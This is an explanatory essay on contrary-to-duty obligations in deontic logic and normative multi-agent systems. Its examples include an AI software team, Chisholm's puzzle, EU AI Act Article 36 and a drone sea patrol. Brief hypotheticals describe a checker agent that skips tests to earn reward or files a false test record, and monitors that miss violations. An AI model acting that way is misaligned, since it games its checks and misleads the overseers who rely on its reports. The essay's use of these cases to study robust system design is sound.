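# Representing the duties of AI agents when some of them fail their obligations

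## Duties divided among agents, and what a violation changes

A multi-agent system is a group of programs, robots or people that act on their own decisions in a shared environment. Designers often divide a task or a safety requirement by giving each agent its own duty. The division works as planned if every agent fulfills its duty. If one does not, the others need duties that fit the new situation, and someone must have written those in advance.

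Take three AI agents that maintain a piece of software. The coder writes a change, the checker tests it, and the deployer releases it to users. The safety requirement is that no untested change reaches users. The designer writes three rules:

1. The coder must pass every finished change to the checker.
2. The checker must test every change it receives and then pass it to the deployer.
3. The deployer must release every change it receives from the checker.

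If all three agents keep to the list, the requirement holds. If the checker skips the test but passes the change on, rule 3 still applies, so a deployer that does its duty releases untested code. The designer could reword rule 3 to cover only tested changes. The deployer would then have no duty to release this change, but it would have no duty to do anything else with it either. It might hold the change, send it back, run the test itself or call a person, and the list gives no reason to prefer any of these. The deployer may not know that the test was skipped.

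*Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (Dam, Mahala and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design for almost exactly this kind of team. A commitment has the form C(x, y, r, u), which means that agent x commits to agent y that if r holds, u will come about. For example, the testing agent commits to the coding agent that test results will be available once the coder has submitted a change. If the results do not arrive, the system is in a violation state, and a second commitment takes effect, such as giving the test to another agent or calling in a human reviewer. This fills part of the gap, but the commitment is between tester and coder, so a deployer would still need a rule for the meantime. The proposal is also largely a plan. The researchers had built the core of the individual agents and left the reasoning about norms between agents to future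 work.

### The basic terms

An obligation, or duty, is what a rule requires of an agent or group. A norm is a rule that makes an act or outcome obligatory, forbidden or permitted, usually under some condition. A normative system is the set of norms that governs a group of agents, such as the three norms listed above. A violation is an act, omission or state that does not meet an obligation in force, whether or not anyone is at fault. The skipped test is a violation even if a crash caused it.

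A monitor, which can be a person, agent or program, has to observe conduct and decide whether an agent has violated a norm. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) gives an example in which three robots serve six offices and no robot may enter an office that another robot occupies. The monitor has cameras in only some of the corridors. In the first step, one robot leaves its office by a corridor with a camera, while the other two enter that office by corridors without one. The two robots that entered have broken the rule, but the monitor has seen only the first robot's lawful move.

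A contrary-to-duty obligation is one that applies because another obligation has gone unmet. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives everyday examples: if you have hurt your friend, you should apologise; if you do not return the books by the due date, you must pay a fine. Such obligations make sense because people sometimes neglect their duties, and what they do next still matters. In both examples, the person who broke the first rule owes the remedy. The software team's case is harder to write down because the checker breaks the rule and the deployer has to know what to do.

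### Possible worlds and the ranking of bad outcomes

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, gives precise meaning to statements about duties by way of possible worlds. A possible world is one complete way things could be. In the standard account some worlds are ideal, meaning that everything in them goes as the norms require. A statement p is obligatory, written O*p*, if p is true in every ideal world. (Strictly, each world has its own set of ideal alternatives. While the norms stay fixed, one set is enough here.)

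For the software team, in every ideal world the checker has tested the change and the deployer releases it. The release therefore counts as obligatory, even when the checker has skipped the test. This result is wrong and dangerous because it requires the deployer to release an untested change.

The fault lies in having only two bins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic*, the standard semantics sorts worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones and ranks them no further. Holding an untested change and releasing it to every user both go into the unacceptable bin, because the checker's duty is unmet in both. The remedy is to rank the worlds from better to worse:

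| The checker | The deployer | Two-way sorting | One possible ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| tests the change | releases it | ideal | 1 (best) |
| tests the change | holds it and alerts a person | not ideal | 2 |
| skips the test | holds the change and alerts a person | not ideal | 3 |
| skips the test | releases the change | not ideal | 4 (worst) |

A conditional obligation, written O(*q*/*p*), then means that *q* is true in the best of the worlds where *p* is true. If the checker skips the test, only the two bottom rows remain. In the better one, the deployer holds the change and alerts a person, so the deployer ought to do that. Parent, a logician who works on these systems, traces the first explicit use of such rankings in print to a 1969 paper by Bengt Hansson, which applied them to contrary-to-duty obligations.

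David Lewis's *Semantic analyses for dyadic deontic logic* illustrates the idea with a robbery. The robbery ought not to happen, so a robbery followed by help ought not to happen either. Yet "you ought to be helped, given that you have been robbed", because among the worlds that contain the robbery, those with help are "the best of a bad lot". The example doesn't specify who ought to help, which a designer who divides duties among several agents must do.

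The ranking and a list of what the remaining agents can do must also come from outside the logic. If the change repairs a flaw that attackers are already using, a designer might reasonably rank releasing it untested above holding it. Mott argues in *On Chisholm's paradox* that our duties depend on the best world we can "get to" from this one, not on a perfect world. The deployer cannot change the fact that the checker did not run the test. But if the deployer can run the test itself, the table needs another row, probably above the one where it only holds the change, and its duty changes accordingly.

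### Preventing a violation and responding to one

A designer can also try to make the violation impossible, which researchers call regimentation. The alternative, enforcement, leaves agents able to break the norm and responds when they do. Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, compare a station whose gates open only for a valid ticket with a train that anyone can board, where inspectors check tickets and penalise passengers without one. In the software team, the equivalent of the gate is a release system that rejects any change without a test record.

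Where such a gate is easy to add, it is probably a good idea. But it acts on the deployer, and the checker can still skip the test. Andrighetto and colleagues explain that an environment can block a forbidden act but can't guarantee a required one, because an autonomous agent decides for itself whether to act. So the gate turns an unsafe release into a stalled one, and somebody still needs a duty to get the work moving again. A gate can also be bypassed, as when a passenger breaks through a station barrier or a checker files a false record.

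There are other reasons why designers of autonomous agents often cannot rely on prevention alone. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that constraints covering every situation are feasible only in small, controlled environments. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on the design of institutions, adds that in an emergency an agent may have good reason to break a rule, as when a driver exceeds the speed limit. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) points out that regimentation also takes away some of the agents' autonomy, which may be the reason for using agents at all. Andrighetto and colleagues also make the point most relevant to divided duties, which is that a designer who rules out illegal behaviour by specification cannot then specify what should happen if it occurs anyway. The original three rules have this defect because,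 although they contain no gate, they read as if violations could not happen.

Enforcement typically works through a chain of norms. In the train example in *Governing Governance*, a passenger must buy a ticket, a passenger without one must pay a fine, and if the passenger refuses to pay, the guard should put them off the train. Each obligation after the first is a contrary-to-duty obligation, and the last falls on the guard rather than the passenger.

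The chain depends on violations being detected. Criado and Such ran simulations with randomly generated agents, actions and norms. In the larger simulations, a monitor with a 60 percent chance of observing any given action detected 49 percent of violations. When it also inferred unobserved actions from observed ones, it detected 72 percent. Detected violations may still go unpunished. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2008), in *Robust Normative Systems*, point out that in large, internet-like systems it may be hard to impose a penalty at all, for instance across national borders.

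### Accidental, self-interested and malicious violations

The reason for a violation affects which response can work. Ågotnes and colleagues distinguish three kinds of violation. Some are accidental, as when a message fails and some agents never learn of the rule. Others are deliberate but rational, where an agent ignores a norm because compliance is not in its interest. The third kind is deliberately irrational, and their example is a computer virus. "Malicious" is a better word for the virus, since its author may have had rational aims.

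The software checker could fail in any of these ways. It might crash before the test, or skip the test because its designer rewards it for the number of changes it passes. An attacker might also have taken control of it to release harmful code. All three failures can look the same to the deployer because, in each case, a change arrives untested. Restarting the checker may fix a crash. A penalty may deter a checker that seeks reward, but it will not stop the attacker.

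Engineers of distributed systems classify failures differently. *BAR Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues) groups broken, misconfigured and malicious machines as "Byzantine", because any of them may deviate from its instructions in any way. Selfish machines, which deviate only to gain by it, form a separate class. This grouping is arguably more useful to a designer who asks whether the system will survive, but anyone who asks who was at fault still needs to distinguish a breakdown from an attack.

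Ignorance of norms is a particular concern with language models. *Reading the Room* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents took part in a community debate with invented norms, so their training data could not help them. Agents that complied gained access to the debate. Baseline agents failed to learn the norms from interaction, even where learning them would have made their answers more accurate, and they copied other agents' meaningless habits along with the enforced rules. Designers can write norms into an agent's instructions, so the result applies mainly to rules that a team follows without stating them.

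Some deliberate violations are the right thing to do. Slavkovik and colleagues describe a robot guide dog whose user tells it to cross on a green light. It detects a car running the red light and moves the other way. In their scheme, the institution should waive the sanction for a justified exception like this one but apply it to an agent that breaks a rule hoping nobody will notice. Similarly, a deployer that holds back untested code under the original rule 3 breaks its duty as written but serves the purpose of the rules. With a contrary-to-duty norm, the deployer could comply with its duty and still serve that purpose.

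### Where the research comes from

This work began in philosophy, where Georg Henrik von Wright published the first plausible system of deontic logic in 1951. In 1963 Roderick Chisholm showed with a four-sentence puzzle that such systems mishandle contrary-to-duty obligations. Computer scientists later took up the subject as normative multi-agent systems. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Boella, Noriega and colleagues, 2009), a volume of seminar papers, dates the field's first two workshops to 2005 and 2007. Chisholm's puzzle remained important in this field. *Deontic Logic* (Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues, 2013) calls reasoning about violations key to analyzing multi-agent systems, because autonomous agents must take norms into account when they decide whether to follow them.

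The newest work uses language-model agents. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), for example, the agents receive their norms in plain language as part of their prompts and can report one another. The older theory only partly applies to such agents. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) objects that this theory assumes somebody designed the agents' decision mechanism, whereas researchers may not know the mechanism inside a language model. The objection is strongest against explanations of why an agent complies. It is weaker against results about how a violation affects the system, since many of those results depend only on what the agents can do.

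### Four questions about any violation

The same four questions apply to a puzzle in logic, a formal model and a working system.

1. What state follows the violation? An untested change may be waiting in a queue, or it may already be running on users' machines.
2. Who then owes what? The checker may still owe the test, the deployer may owe a delay and a warning, and the coder may owe nothing new.
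3. Does the safety property still hold? A safety property is a condition that must never fail, here that no untested change reaches users. It can survive a violation, as it does when the deployer holds the change, and a system is robust to the extent that it does so whichever agent fails.
4. Who answers for the failure? Blame is the judgement that a particular agent is at fault. Accountability is the requirement to explain one's conduct to someone and accept the consequences. If untested code reaches users, the checker skipped its test, the deployer followed rule 3 to the letter, and the designer wrote rule 3.

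## Chisholm's puzzle, with one agent and with two

Chisholm's puzzle concerns a man whose neighbours need help. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, give the four sentences roughly as follows:

1. The man ought to go to his neighbours' assistance.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
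4. He does not go.

The sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. Most people would also conclude that the man ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming, presumably because they would then wait for him instead of looking for help elsewhere. The third sentence is a contrary-to-duty obligation. In standard deontic logic, the obvious translations either contradict each other or include at least one that follows from the others.

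### Deriving the contradiction

Let *g* stand for "the man goes" and *t* for "he tells them he is coming". The arrow in *p* → *q* means "if *p*, then *q*", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The arrow is weaker than the everyday "if", because ordinary logic counts *p* → *q* as true whenever *p* is false. Standard deontic logic adds the operator O ("it is obligatory that") and reasons with two axioms and two rules:

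- **Axiom K:** O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*). If a conditional is obligatory and its condition is obligatory, then its consequent is obligatory too.
- **Axiom D:** ¬(O*p* ∧ O¬*p*). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- **Modus ponens:** from *p* and *p* → *q*, infer *q*.
- **Necessitation:** if *p* is a theorem of the logic, then O*p* is one too.

Necessitation and K together give the sensible result that if *p* logically implies *q*, then O*p* implies O*q*, although necessitation looks strange on its own. For example, someone who must post a letter today must post a letter.

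The contradiction takes four steps from Chisholm's sentences:

| Line | Formula | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O*g* | first sentence |
| 2 | O(*g* → *t*) | second sentence |
| 3 | ¬*g* → O¬*t* | third sentence |
| 4 | ¬*g* | fourth sentence |
| 5 | O*g* → O*t* | line 2 and axiom K |
| 6 | O*t* | lines 1 and 5, modus ponens |
| 7 | O¬*t* | lines 3 and 4, modus ponens |
| 8 | O*t* ∧ O¬*t* | lines 6 and 7; axiom D rules this out |

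The man must tell his neighbours that he is coming, and he must not tell them. Line 6 depends on what he ought to do, regardless of the fact that he stays at home, while line 7 depends on that fact.

One might blame the translation. Line 2 has the O in front of the whole conditional, while line 3 has it inside. The English sentences differ in the same way, but a logician could try the other combinations:

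| "If he goes, he tells them" | "If he does not go, he does not tell them" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(*g* → *t*) | ¬*g* → O¬*t* | contradiction |
| *g* → O*t* | ¬*g* → O¬*t* | *g* → O*t* follows from ¬*g* |
| O(*g* → *t*) | O(¬*g* → ¬*t*) | O(¬*g* → ¬*t*) follows from O*g* |
| *g* → O*t* | O(¬*g* → ¬*t*) | both conditionals are redundant |

The formula *g* → O*t* follows from ¬*g* because a material conditional is true whenever its condition is false. But the fact that the man stays at home shouldn't imply anything about what he would be obliged to do if he went.

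The formula O(¬*g* → ¬*t*) is redundant because it follows from O*g*. "He goes" logically implies "he goes or he does not tell them", which is another way to write ¬*g* → ¬*t*. By the same step, O*g* yields O(¬*g* → *x*) for any *x*, including O(¬*g* → *t*). For the software team, the checker's duty to test would yield "it ought to be that if the checker does not test, the deployer releases the change". A contrary-to-duty rule in this form gives no guidance, because the opposite rule also holds.

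Another quick fix is to drop axiom D, on the ground that real moral dilemmas exist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a promise to help a friend on Friday and an apology owed on Saturday if you break it. Without D, the logic still yields both a duty to apologise and a duty not to. Together these imply a duty to do anything at all, since a contradiction implies everything. The logic also yields a duty to keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it, which logicians call the pragmatic oddity.

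Pigozzi and van der Torre describe another translation that avoids both the contradiction and the redundancy. It makes *g* → O*t* and ¬*g* → O¬*t* necessary truths, so neither follows just from the man staying at home. Since he stays at home, O¬*t* holds. O*g* also holds, so in every ideal world he goes to his neighbours without telling them, which the second sentence was supposed to rule out.

### Forrester's gentle murderer

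Forrester's 1984 puzzle uses fewer sentences than Chisholm's. Its premises are that you must not kill, but that if you do kill, you ought to kill gently. Suppose someone kills. He then ought to kill gently, and since killing gently logically implies killing, he ought to kill.

Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, use this example because some repairs that work elsewhere fail on it. Giving the two duties different times doesn't help, since the killing and the gentleness happen at the same moment. Distinguishing acts from states of affairs doesn't help either, because both duties concern acts. In a variant that concerns only states, a holiday cottage must have no fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. Prakken and Sergot also object to giving up the rule that O*p* implies O*q* whenever *p* implies *q*, because someone who must not kill has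 to be able to infer that he must not kill by strangling.

### Ranked worlds, contexts and times

The main repair is the ranking of worlds from the previous section. For Chisholm's man it runs from best to worst:

1. *g* ∧ *t*: he goes and tells them.
2. *g* ∧ ¬*t*: he goes without telling them.
3. ¬*g* ∧ ¬*t*: he stays at home and does not tell them he is coming.
4. ¬*g* ∧ *t*: he stays at home and tells them he is coming.

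The table for the software team has the same order, where *g* means "the checker tests the change" and *t* means "the deployer releases it".

We can now read each duty off the list. O*g* is true because he goes in the best world. The conditional obligation O(*t*/*g*) is true because *t* is true in the better of the two worlds where he goes. O(¬*t*/¬*g*) is true because ¬*t* is true in the better of the two where he stays at home. All three are true even when the man stays at home. Adding further fallback duties only requires finer distinctions between the worlds at the bottom of the list.

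As with the software team, someone has to supply part of the ranking. The four sentences rank *g* ∧ *t* highest and ¬*g* ∧ ¬*t* above ¬*g* ∧ *t*, but do not settle whether turning up unannounced is better than staying at home and keeping quiet. (The later sea patrol case ranks violations by severity.) More seriously, the man can no longer use the logic to work out what to do. O(¬*t*/¬*g*) and ¬*g* do not yield O¬*t*, and the plain duty O*t* still holds because he tells them in the best world.

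Prakken and Sergot read such conditional duties as relative to a context, meaning the acts or situations an agent treats as settled when deciding what to do. For example, a murderer deciding how to kill takes the killing as given. Whoever made the rules need not do so, and can still forbid the killing.

They also insist that a fallback duty does not cancel the original one. Suppose the cottage rules allow a fence if the cottage is by the sea. An owner by the sea who puts up a fence has broken no rule. An inland owner with a white fence has followed the fallback rule but still owes any fine for having a fence. If the fallback cancelled the original rule, the logic would treat these two owners alike. In a team, it would also erase the record that the checker failed in its duty.

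The difficulty with contexts is deciding which other duties still apply inside them. Prakken and Sergot imagine the rule "if you kill, offer a cigarette first" alongside a general duty not to offer cigarettes. The two are consistent if the rule describes the best of the worlds with a killing, but they conflict if it describes the worlds with a killing that are most like the ideal ones. Their first attempt at a principle for deciding which duties still apply allowed inferences they did not want. Software designers face a similar choice. When a deployer holds an untested change, which should not have happened, the designer has to decide which of its ordinary duties, such as meeting release deadlines, still apply.

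Another repair attaches times to duties. The duty to keep a promise applies until Friday and the duty to apologise applies afterwards, so the two never compete. This works well when the violation comes before the response, as with robbery and punishment. It works less well for Chisholm's man, who would normally tell his neighbours before setting out, so his failure to go is still in the future when he has to decide whether to tell them. Some examples have no order in time. In one that Pigozzi and van der Torre take from Prakken and Sergot, there ought to be no dog, there should be a sign if there is a dog and no sign if there is none, and there is a dog.

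### When a conditional duty becomes an actual one

To act on a conditional duty, an agent has to turn it into an unconditional one, a step that logicians call detachment. Two principles compete:

- **Factual detachment:** if the condition is true, the duty applies. From O(¬*t*/¬*g*) and ¬*g*, infer O¬*t*.
- **Deontic detachment:** if the condition is obligatory, the duty applies. From O(*t*/*g*) and O*g*, infer O*t*.

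Factual and deontic detachment each sound reasonable, but together they bring back the contradiction. Without factual detachment, a contrary-to-duty rule gives no instruction in the situation it was written for, but accepting it seems to let the man change his duties simply by deciding to stay at home. Deontic detachment lets someone who intends to do his duty plan ahead, but it also requires the man to announce a visit he will not make.

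Carmo and Jones proposed a compromise in 2002, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in detail. They distinguish actual from ideal obligations. A conditional duty becomes an actual obligation if its condition is fixed, given what the agents have decided and other facts, and the agent can still either fulfil or violate the duty. An ideal obligation depends only on what would be fixed whatever the agents decided. If you have decided to break your promise, you ideally ought to keep it and not apologise, but you actually ought to apologise. This avoids both a contradiction and the pragmatic oddity.

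The encyclopedia raises two objections. First, the word "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here, since the two duties appear to differ only in when they apply. Second, it is unclear which kind of obligation should guide action, because nobody can satisfy both. The actual obligation may guide the agent while the ideal one lets a monitor record what went wrong, but this only partly answers the second objection. An agent that could still change its mind and keep the promise should presumably not treat it as already broken.

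Factual detachment is easier to accept when the condition is someone else's conduct. Chisholm's man can still go, so treating his absence as fixed excuses him too easily. A deployer usually can't make the checker do its job, and taking the checker's failure as given doesn't excuse the deployer.

### The puzzle split between two agents

Suppose that B has to go to the neighbours and A has to tell them that B is coming. Each agent gets its own operator, O_B or O_A, with its own copies of K and D:

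1. O_B *g*: B ought to go.
2. O_A(*g* → *t*): A ought to see to it that if B goes, the neighbours know.
3. ¬*g* → O_A ¬*t*: if B does not go, A ought not to say that B is coming.
4. ¬*g*: B does not go.

The last two lines still yield O_A ¬*t*. A contradiction would also need O_A *t*. Axiom K turns O_A(*g* → *t*) into O_A *g* → O_A *t*, but getting O_A *t* from this requires O_A *g*. The list contains only O_B *g*, because going is B's duty and not A's, so the contradiction cannot be derived this way.

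No other route leads to a contradiction, because all four lines are true in the following situation. B stays at home, but goes in every world that is ideal for B. In every world that is ideal for A, B stays at home and A keeps quiet. O_A *t* is false in this situation.

B stays at home in all of A's ideal worlds, because *g* → *t* and ¬*t* are both true in every such world and together imply ¬*g*. The four lines therefore yield O_A ¬*g*, which literally means that A's norms require B not to help. A person would ignore this, but a planning program that treated every formula beginning with O_A as a goal would try to bring about B's failure to help. Conditional obligations for each agent, O_A(*t*/*g*) and O_A(¬*t*/¬*g*), do not have this consequence, so they are probably the safer notation.

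The contradiction returns if the designer uses a single "ought" for both agents, because the formulas are then the original O*g*, O(*g* → *t*) and ¬*g* → O¬*t*, and the eight-line derivation applies unchanged. It also returns if the designer keeps separate operators but adds the principle that the team owes whatever a member owes. O_B *g* then gives O*g*, O_A(*g* → *t*) gives O(*g* → *t*), and O_A ¬*t* gives O¬*t*, so the team must both tell the neighbours and not tell them. The principle is tempting because people outside a team mostly care about what the team does. Users of the software, for example, want no untested code, whichever agent was supposed to prevent it.

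Pigozzi and van der Torre give a two-agent version of the puzzle in which one agent has a task and the second must punish the first if and only if the first does not do the task. They write that the paradox disappears "in a way" once duties belong to different agents, but warn that agency can distract from the point of the example. They consider it a separate open problem how to derive duties when agents cannot assume that others comply.

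The separate operators partly answer the first two of the four questions in the previous section. They record that B stayed at home and that A must not announce a visit. But if A keeps quiet, A has done everything the formulas require, and the neighbours still have no help. The formulas do not settle whether A should go in B's place, find someone else or warn the neighbours that nobody is coming. Punishment also leaves the original task undone. No formula expresses a safety property, so there is none to check after B's failure. Together, O_B *g* and ¬*g* identify B as the violator, but they do not show whether B could have gone, since B's car may have broken down.

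The pair's joint duty therefore has to be stated separately, for example as a duty to ensure that the neighbours either get help or learn in time that none is coming. There also have to be rules about who acts on that duty. Reparation clauses, discussed later in an example with two factory robots, are one way to write such rules.

### A two-agent duty in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains duties with this structure. Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, single out Article 36(4), under which a notified body's failure creates a duty for the notifying authority. A notified body is an organisation that assesses whether high-risk AI systems meet the Act's requirements, and a notifying authority is the national authority that designates and monitors these bodies. Because the duties bind organisations rather than AI agents, they test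 the notation on a real legal text but provide no evidence about how software behaves.

The EU has amended the Act since their analysis. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and is in force. According to the text from the Council of the EU (2026), it changes Articles 28, 29 and 30 and then goes straight to Article 40. The rules on failing notified bodies therefore stand unchanged. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the amended Act, has the same wording for paragraph 4 as the EU AI Act's *Article 36* that took effect in August 2025. The Act sets out this chain:

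| Situation | Who acts | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The authority has sufficient reason to think that the body no longer meets its requirements or is failing its obligations | notifying authority | must investigate without delay and hear the body's views |
| The authority concludes that this is so | notifying authority | must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, depending on the seriousness of the failure, and inform the Commission and the other Member States |
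| The designation is restricted, suspended or withdrawn | notified body | must inform the providers concerned within 10 days |
| The same | notifying authority | must assess the effect on certificates and require the body to suspend or withdraw any that it unduly issued |
| The Commission itself finds that the body does not meet the requirements | Commission | must inform the Member State and request corrective measures |
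| The Member State does not take them | Commission | may suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation |

To put this in Chisholm's form, let B be the notified body and A the authority. Let *g* mean that B meets its requirements and *t* that A leaves B's designation unchanged. The formulas O_B *g* and O_A(¬*t*/¬*g*) then match the Act fairly well. Article 36(4) does not explicitly state the remaining sentence, that A must leave a compliant body's designation unchanged.

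Lawniczak and Benzmüller have to add a sentence of this kind themselves. In their version, the authority must not start an investigation if the body complies. They note that "need not" may fit better than "must not" in a parallel example, where providers correct faulty systems. If the authority merely need not investigate a compliant body, it has no duty not to investigate that the contrary-to-duty obligation could contradict, even with a single undivided "ought".

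They raise a further complication about the words "no longer". Article 30 lets authorities notify only bodies that have satisfied the requirements, so a body that met them when it was notified but stopped meeting them later has not, strictly, violated that article. On this reading, the duty to investigate is an ordinary one. But Article 31 also says that notified bodies "shall satisfy" certain requirements, which looks like a continuing duty, and Article 36(4) also covers bodies that fail their obligations. For those bodies at least, the authority's duty to investigate is plainly a contrary-to-duty obligation.

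The Act also bases the authority's duty to act on what the authority has reason to believe or has concluded, not on the violation itself. The authority therefore owes nothing yet if a body fails and nobody notices, but it must act even if it wrongly concludes that a body has failed. Logicians who debate detachment usually take the facts as given, whereas a deployer that cannot see whether a test took place is more like the authority.

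After a violation, AI systems may be on the market with certificates from a body that was not doing its job. The Act states the shared aim that separate duties leave out, which is "the continuing conformity of high-risk AI systems on the market". If the authority withdraws the body's designation, properly issued certificates remain valid for nine months only if a national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and another notified body confirms in writing that it takes immediate responsibility for those systems. Article 36 does not oblige any other body to volunteer, and if none does, the certificates lose this protection. This default is cautious because safety at this point does not depend on a backup agent doing its duty.

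The last step in the chain is weaker, because if both the notified body and the Member State fail, the Commission "may" withdraw the designation but does not have to. These arrangements have probably had little use so far. Article 36 has applied since August 2025, but under the amended dates the main requirements on high-risk systems apply only from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

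Lawniczak and Benzmüller also encoded parts of the Act in a proof assistant, a program that checks logical derivations. The logic of Carmo and Jones handled selected contrary-to-duty obligations without problems, but representing agents was harder. The researchers tried a logic that combines time, duty and action, but their software could not find a model to confirm that the encoding was consistent. They then added agents to the Carmo and Jones logic in two ways. One version has a separate duty operator for each type of agent, which makes it rigid. The other has a single operator that takes the agent as an input. It can express duties for particular groups of agents but did not handle contrary-to-duty obligations well, and a duty like the one in Article 36(4) requires both.

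### Tests of language models

Logicians always test a new deontic logic on contrary-to-duty examples first, according to Pigozzi and van der Torre. Recent tests of how language models reason with norms have mostly covered other things.

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested five models on 11 patterns of one-step inference, such as from "obligatory" to "permitted", and on 8 patterns with two premises. None of the 19 patterns is contrary-to-duty. GPT-4o did best, solving 84 percent of the one-step problems without worked examples and 97 percent with one example per pattern. On the two-premise problems, it solved 78 percent without examples and 92 percent with them. These models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, so the scores are weak evidence of what a new agent would get right.

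GPT-4o did poorly on the step from obligation to permission, but the test may be partly to blame. In one item, the model did not conclude from "you must look after your health" that you "can choose to" do so, which is arguably the correct reading of the English. Its trouble with denying the antecedent is more relevant here. If first-year students must submit assignments and Mia is not a first-year student, it does not follow that she has no duty to submit them. Similarly, a deployer that must release tested changes cannot infer from this rule alone what its duty is when a change is untested.

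*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Wason's selection task, in which the solver sees four facts and picks the ones that need checking to find out whether someone has broken a rule. This resembles a monitor's work. In one item, the guard is obliged to unlock the door if it is sunny. The right choices are the sunny day and the guard who leaves, and three of nine models picked exactly those. Five of the nine were right on a rule with a negative condition. The paper presents both items as examples of errors, so these are not typical success rates. Each item has only one rule, with no second rule for what to do after a violation.

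*DeonticBench* (2026) tested whether models could apply real statutes and policies. All eight general-purpose models and three coding models struggled with the hard subsets, and more reasoning effort did not consistently help. Statutes contain many penalties and remedies, so the benchmark could well include contrary-to-duty rules, but its main findings cover rule-based reasoning as a whole and do not report results for those rules separately.

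Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, come closest to the subject of this section, because two of the four logics they compare can express contrary-to-duty obligations. A language model translates an argument into one of the logics and a theorem prover checks it. If the proof fails, the model can revise its explanation up to three times. The best result, 78 percent of 103 problems, came from GPT-4o with a logic called KD, while the two richer logics led to more malformed formulas. But the types of problem they list, such as conflicts between ethical principles and reasoning from defaults, do not include contrary-to-duty cases. KD is another name for standard deontic logic, in which Chisholm's four sentences lead to a contradiction, so its lead on these problems is no reason to use it for rules about what to do after a violation.

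## A sea patrol: backup duties and the severity of violations

Chisholm's puzzle has four possible worlds, which a designer can rank by hand. A team with more agents and more norms soon has too many. Gasparini, Norman and colleagues, in *Severity-Sensitive Robustness Analysis in Normative Systems*, therefore compute the ranking from the norms themselves. In their example, a drone, a helicopter and a patrol boat guard a restricted area at sea under five norms:

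1. The drone must monitor the area.
2. If the drone does not monitor the area, the helicopter must.
3. If an unauthorised vessel is in the area, one of the three agents must intercept it.
4. If no agent intercepts it, one of the three must send a report to headquarters.
5. The drone must not reveal its position.

Norms 2 and 4 are contrary-to-duty obligations, or backup duties. The safety property is that no unauthorised vessel enters the area without being reported, although the team would rather intercept it.

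### The norms as conditional obligations

Let *d* mean that the drone monitors the area, *h* that the helicopter does, *i* that one of the three agents intercepts the intruder, *r* that someone reports it, and *v* that the drone has revealed its position. For simplicity, the researchers assume that an intruder has already entered, so norm 3 needs no condition.

| Norm | Formula | The team breaks it if |
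|---|---|---|
| 1 | O*d* | the drone does not monitor |
| 2 | O(*h*/¬*d*) | neither the drone nor the helicopter monitors |
| 3 | O*i* | nobody intercepts |
| 4 | O(*r*/¬*i*) | nobody intercepts and nobody reports |
| 5 | O¬*v* | the drone reveals its position |

Some combinations are physically impossible. Neither aircraft can monitor and intercept at the same time, and a drone that intercepts a vessel reveals its position. The example also excludes worlds where both aircraft monitor, where two agents intercept, or where someone reports a vessel that another agent intercepts. These last three exclusions reflect operating procedures that an agent could break, but treating such breaches as impossible keeps the example small. That leaves 24 possible worlds. The team meets all five norms in only two of them, where the drone monitors unseen while either the boat or the helicopter intercepts.

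### Ranking the worlds

If severity is ignored, one world is better than another if it meets at least one norm that the other breaks and breaks none that the other meets. If each world breaks a norm that the other meets, neither is better. Worlds that have no better world get rank 1. The rank of any other world is one more than the highest rank number among the worlds better than it. In this example, the rank equals one plus the number of broken norms.

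Suppose the drone stays at its post, nobody intercepts the intruder, and someone reports it. The team has broken only norm 3, so this world has rank 2. Now suppose the drone leaves its post to intercept the intruder while the helicopter monitors the area. This breaks norms 1 and 5, so this world has rank 3. The method therefore ranks a world where the intruder gets away as better than one where the drone stops it, which is the opposite of what the patrol wants.

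The researchers therefore add a severity order. Breaking norm 3 or 4 is worse than breaking norm 2, which is worse than breaking norm 1 or 5. The order is partial, so it doesn't rank norm 1 against norm 5, or norm 3 against norm 4. A world can now beat another despite breaking norms that the other meets, as long as it meets a norm that the other breaks and that is more severe than all of those. The world where the drone intercepts now beats the one with only a report, because norm 3 is more severe than norms 1 and 5.

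The table below shows the rank of every combination, first without and then with severity. Gasparini and colleagues give the ranks of five worlds, and the other ranks follow from their rule.

| | Someone intercepts | Someone only reports | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone monitors, position secret | 1 → 1 | **2 → 6** | 3 → 11 |
| Drone monitors, position known | 2 → 2 | 3 → 7 | 4 → 12 |
| Helicopter monitors, drone's position secret | 2 → 2 | 3 → 7 | 4 → 12 |
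| Helicopter monitors, drone's position known | **3 → 3** | 4 → 8 | 5 → 13 |
| Nobody monitors, drone's position secret | 3 → 4 | 4 → 9 | 5 → 14 |
| Nobody monitors, drone's position known | 4 → 5 | 5 → 10 | 6 → 15 |

The world with only a report falls from rank 2 to rank 6, behind every world with an interception. The world where the drone leaves its post to intercept stays at rank 3.

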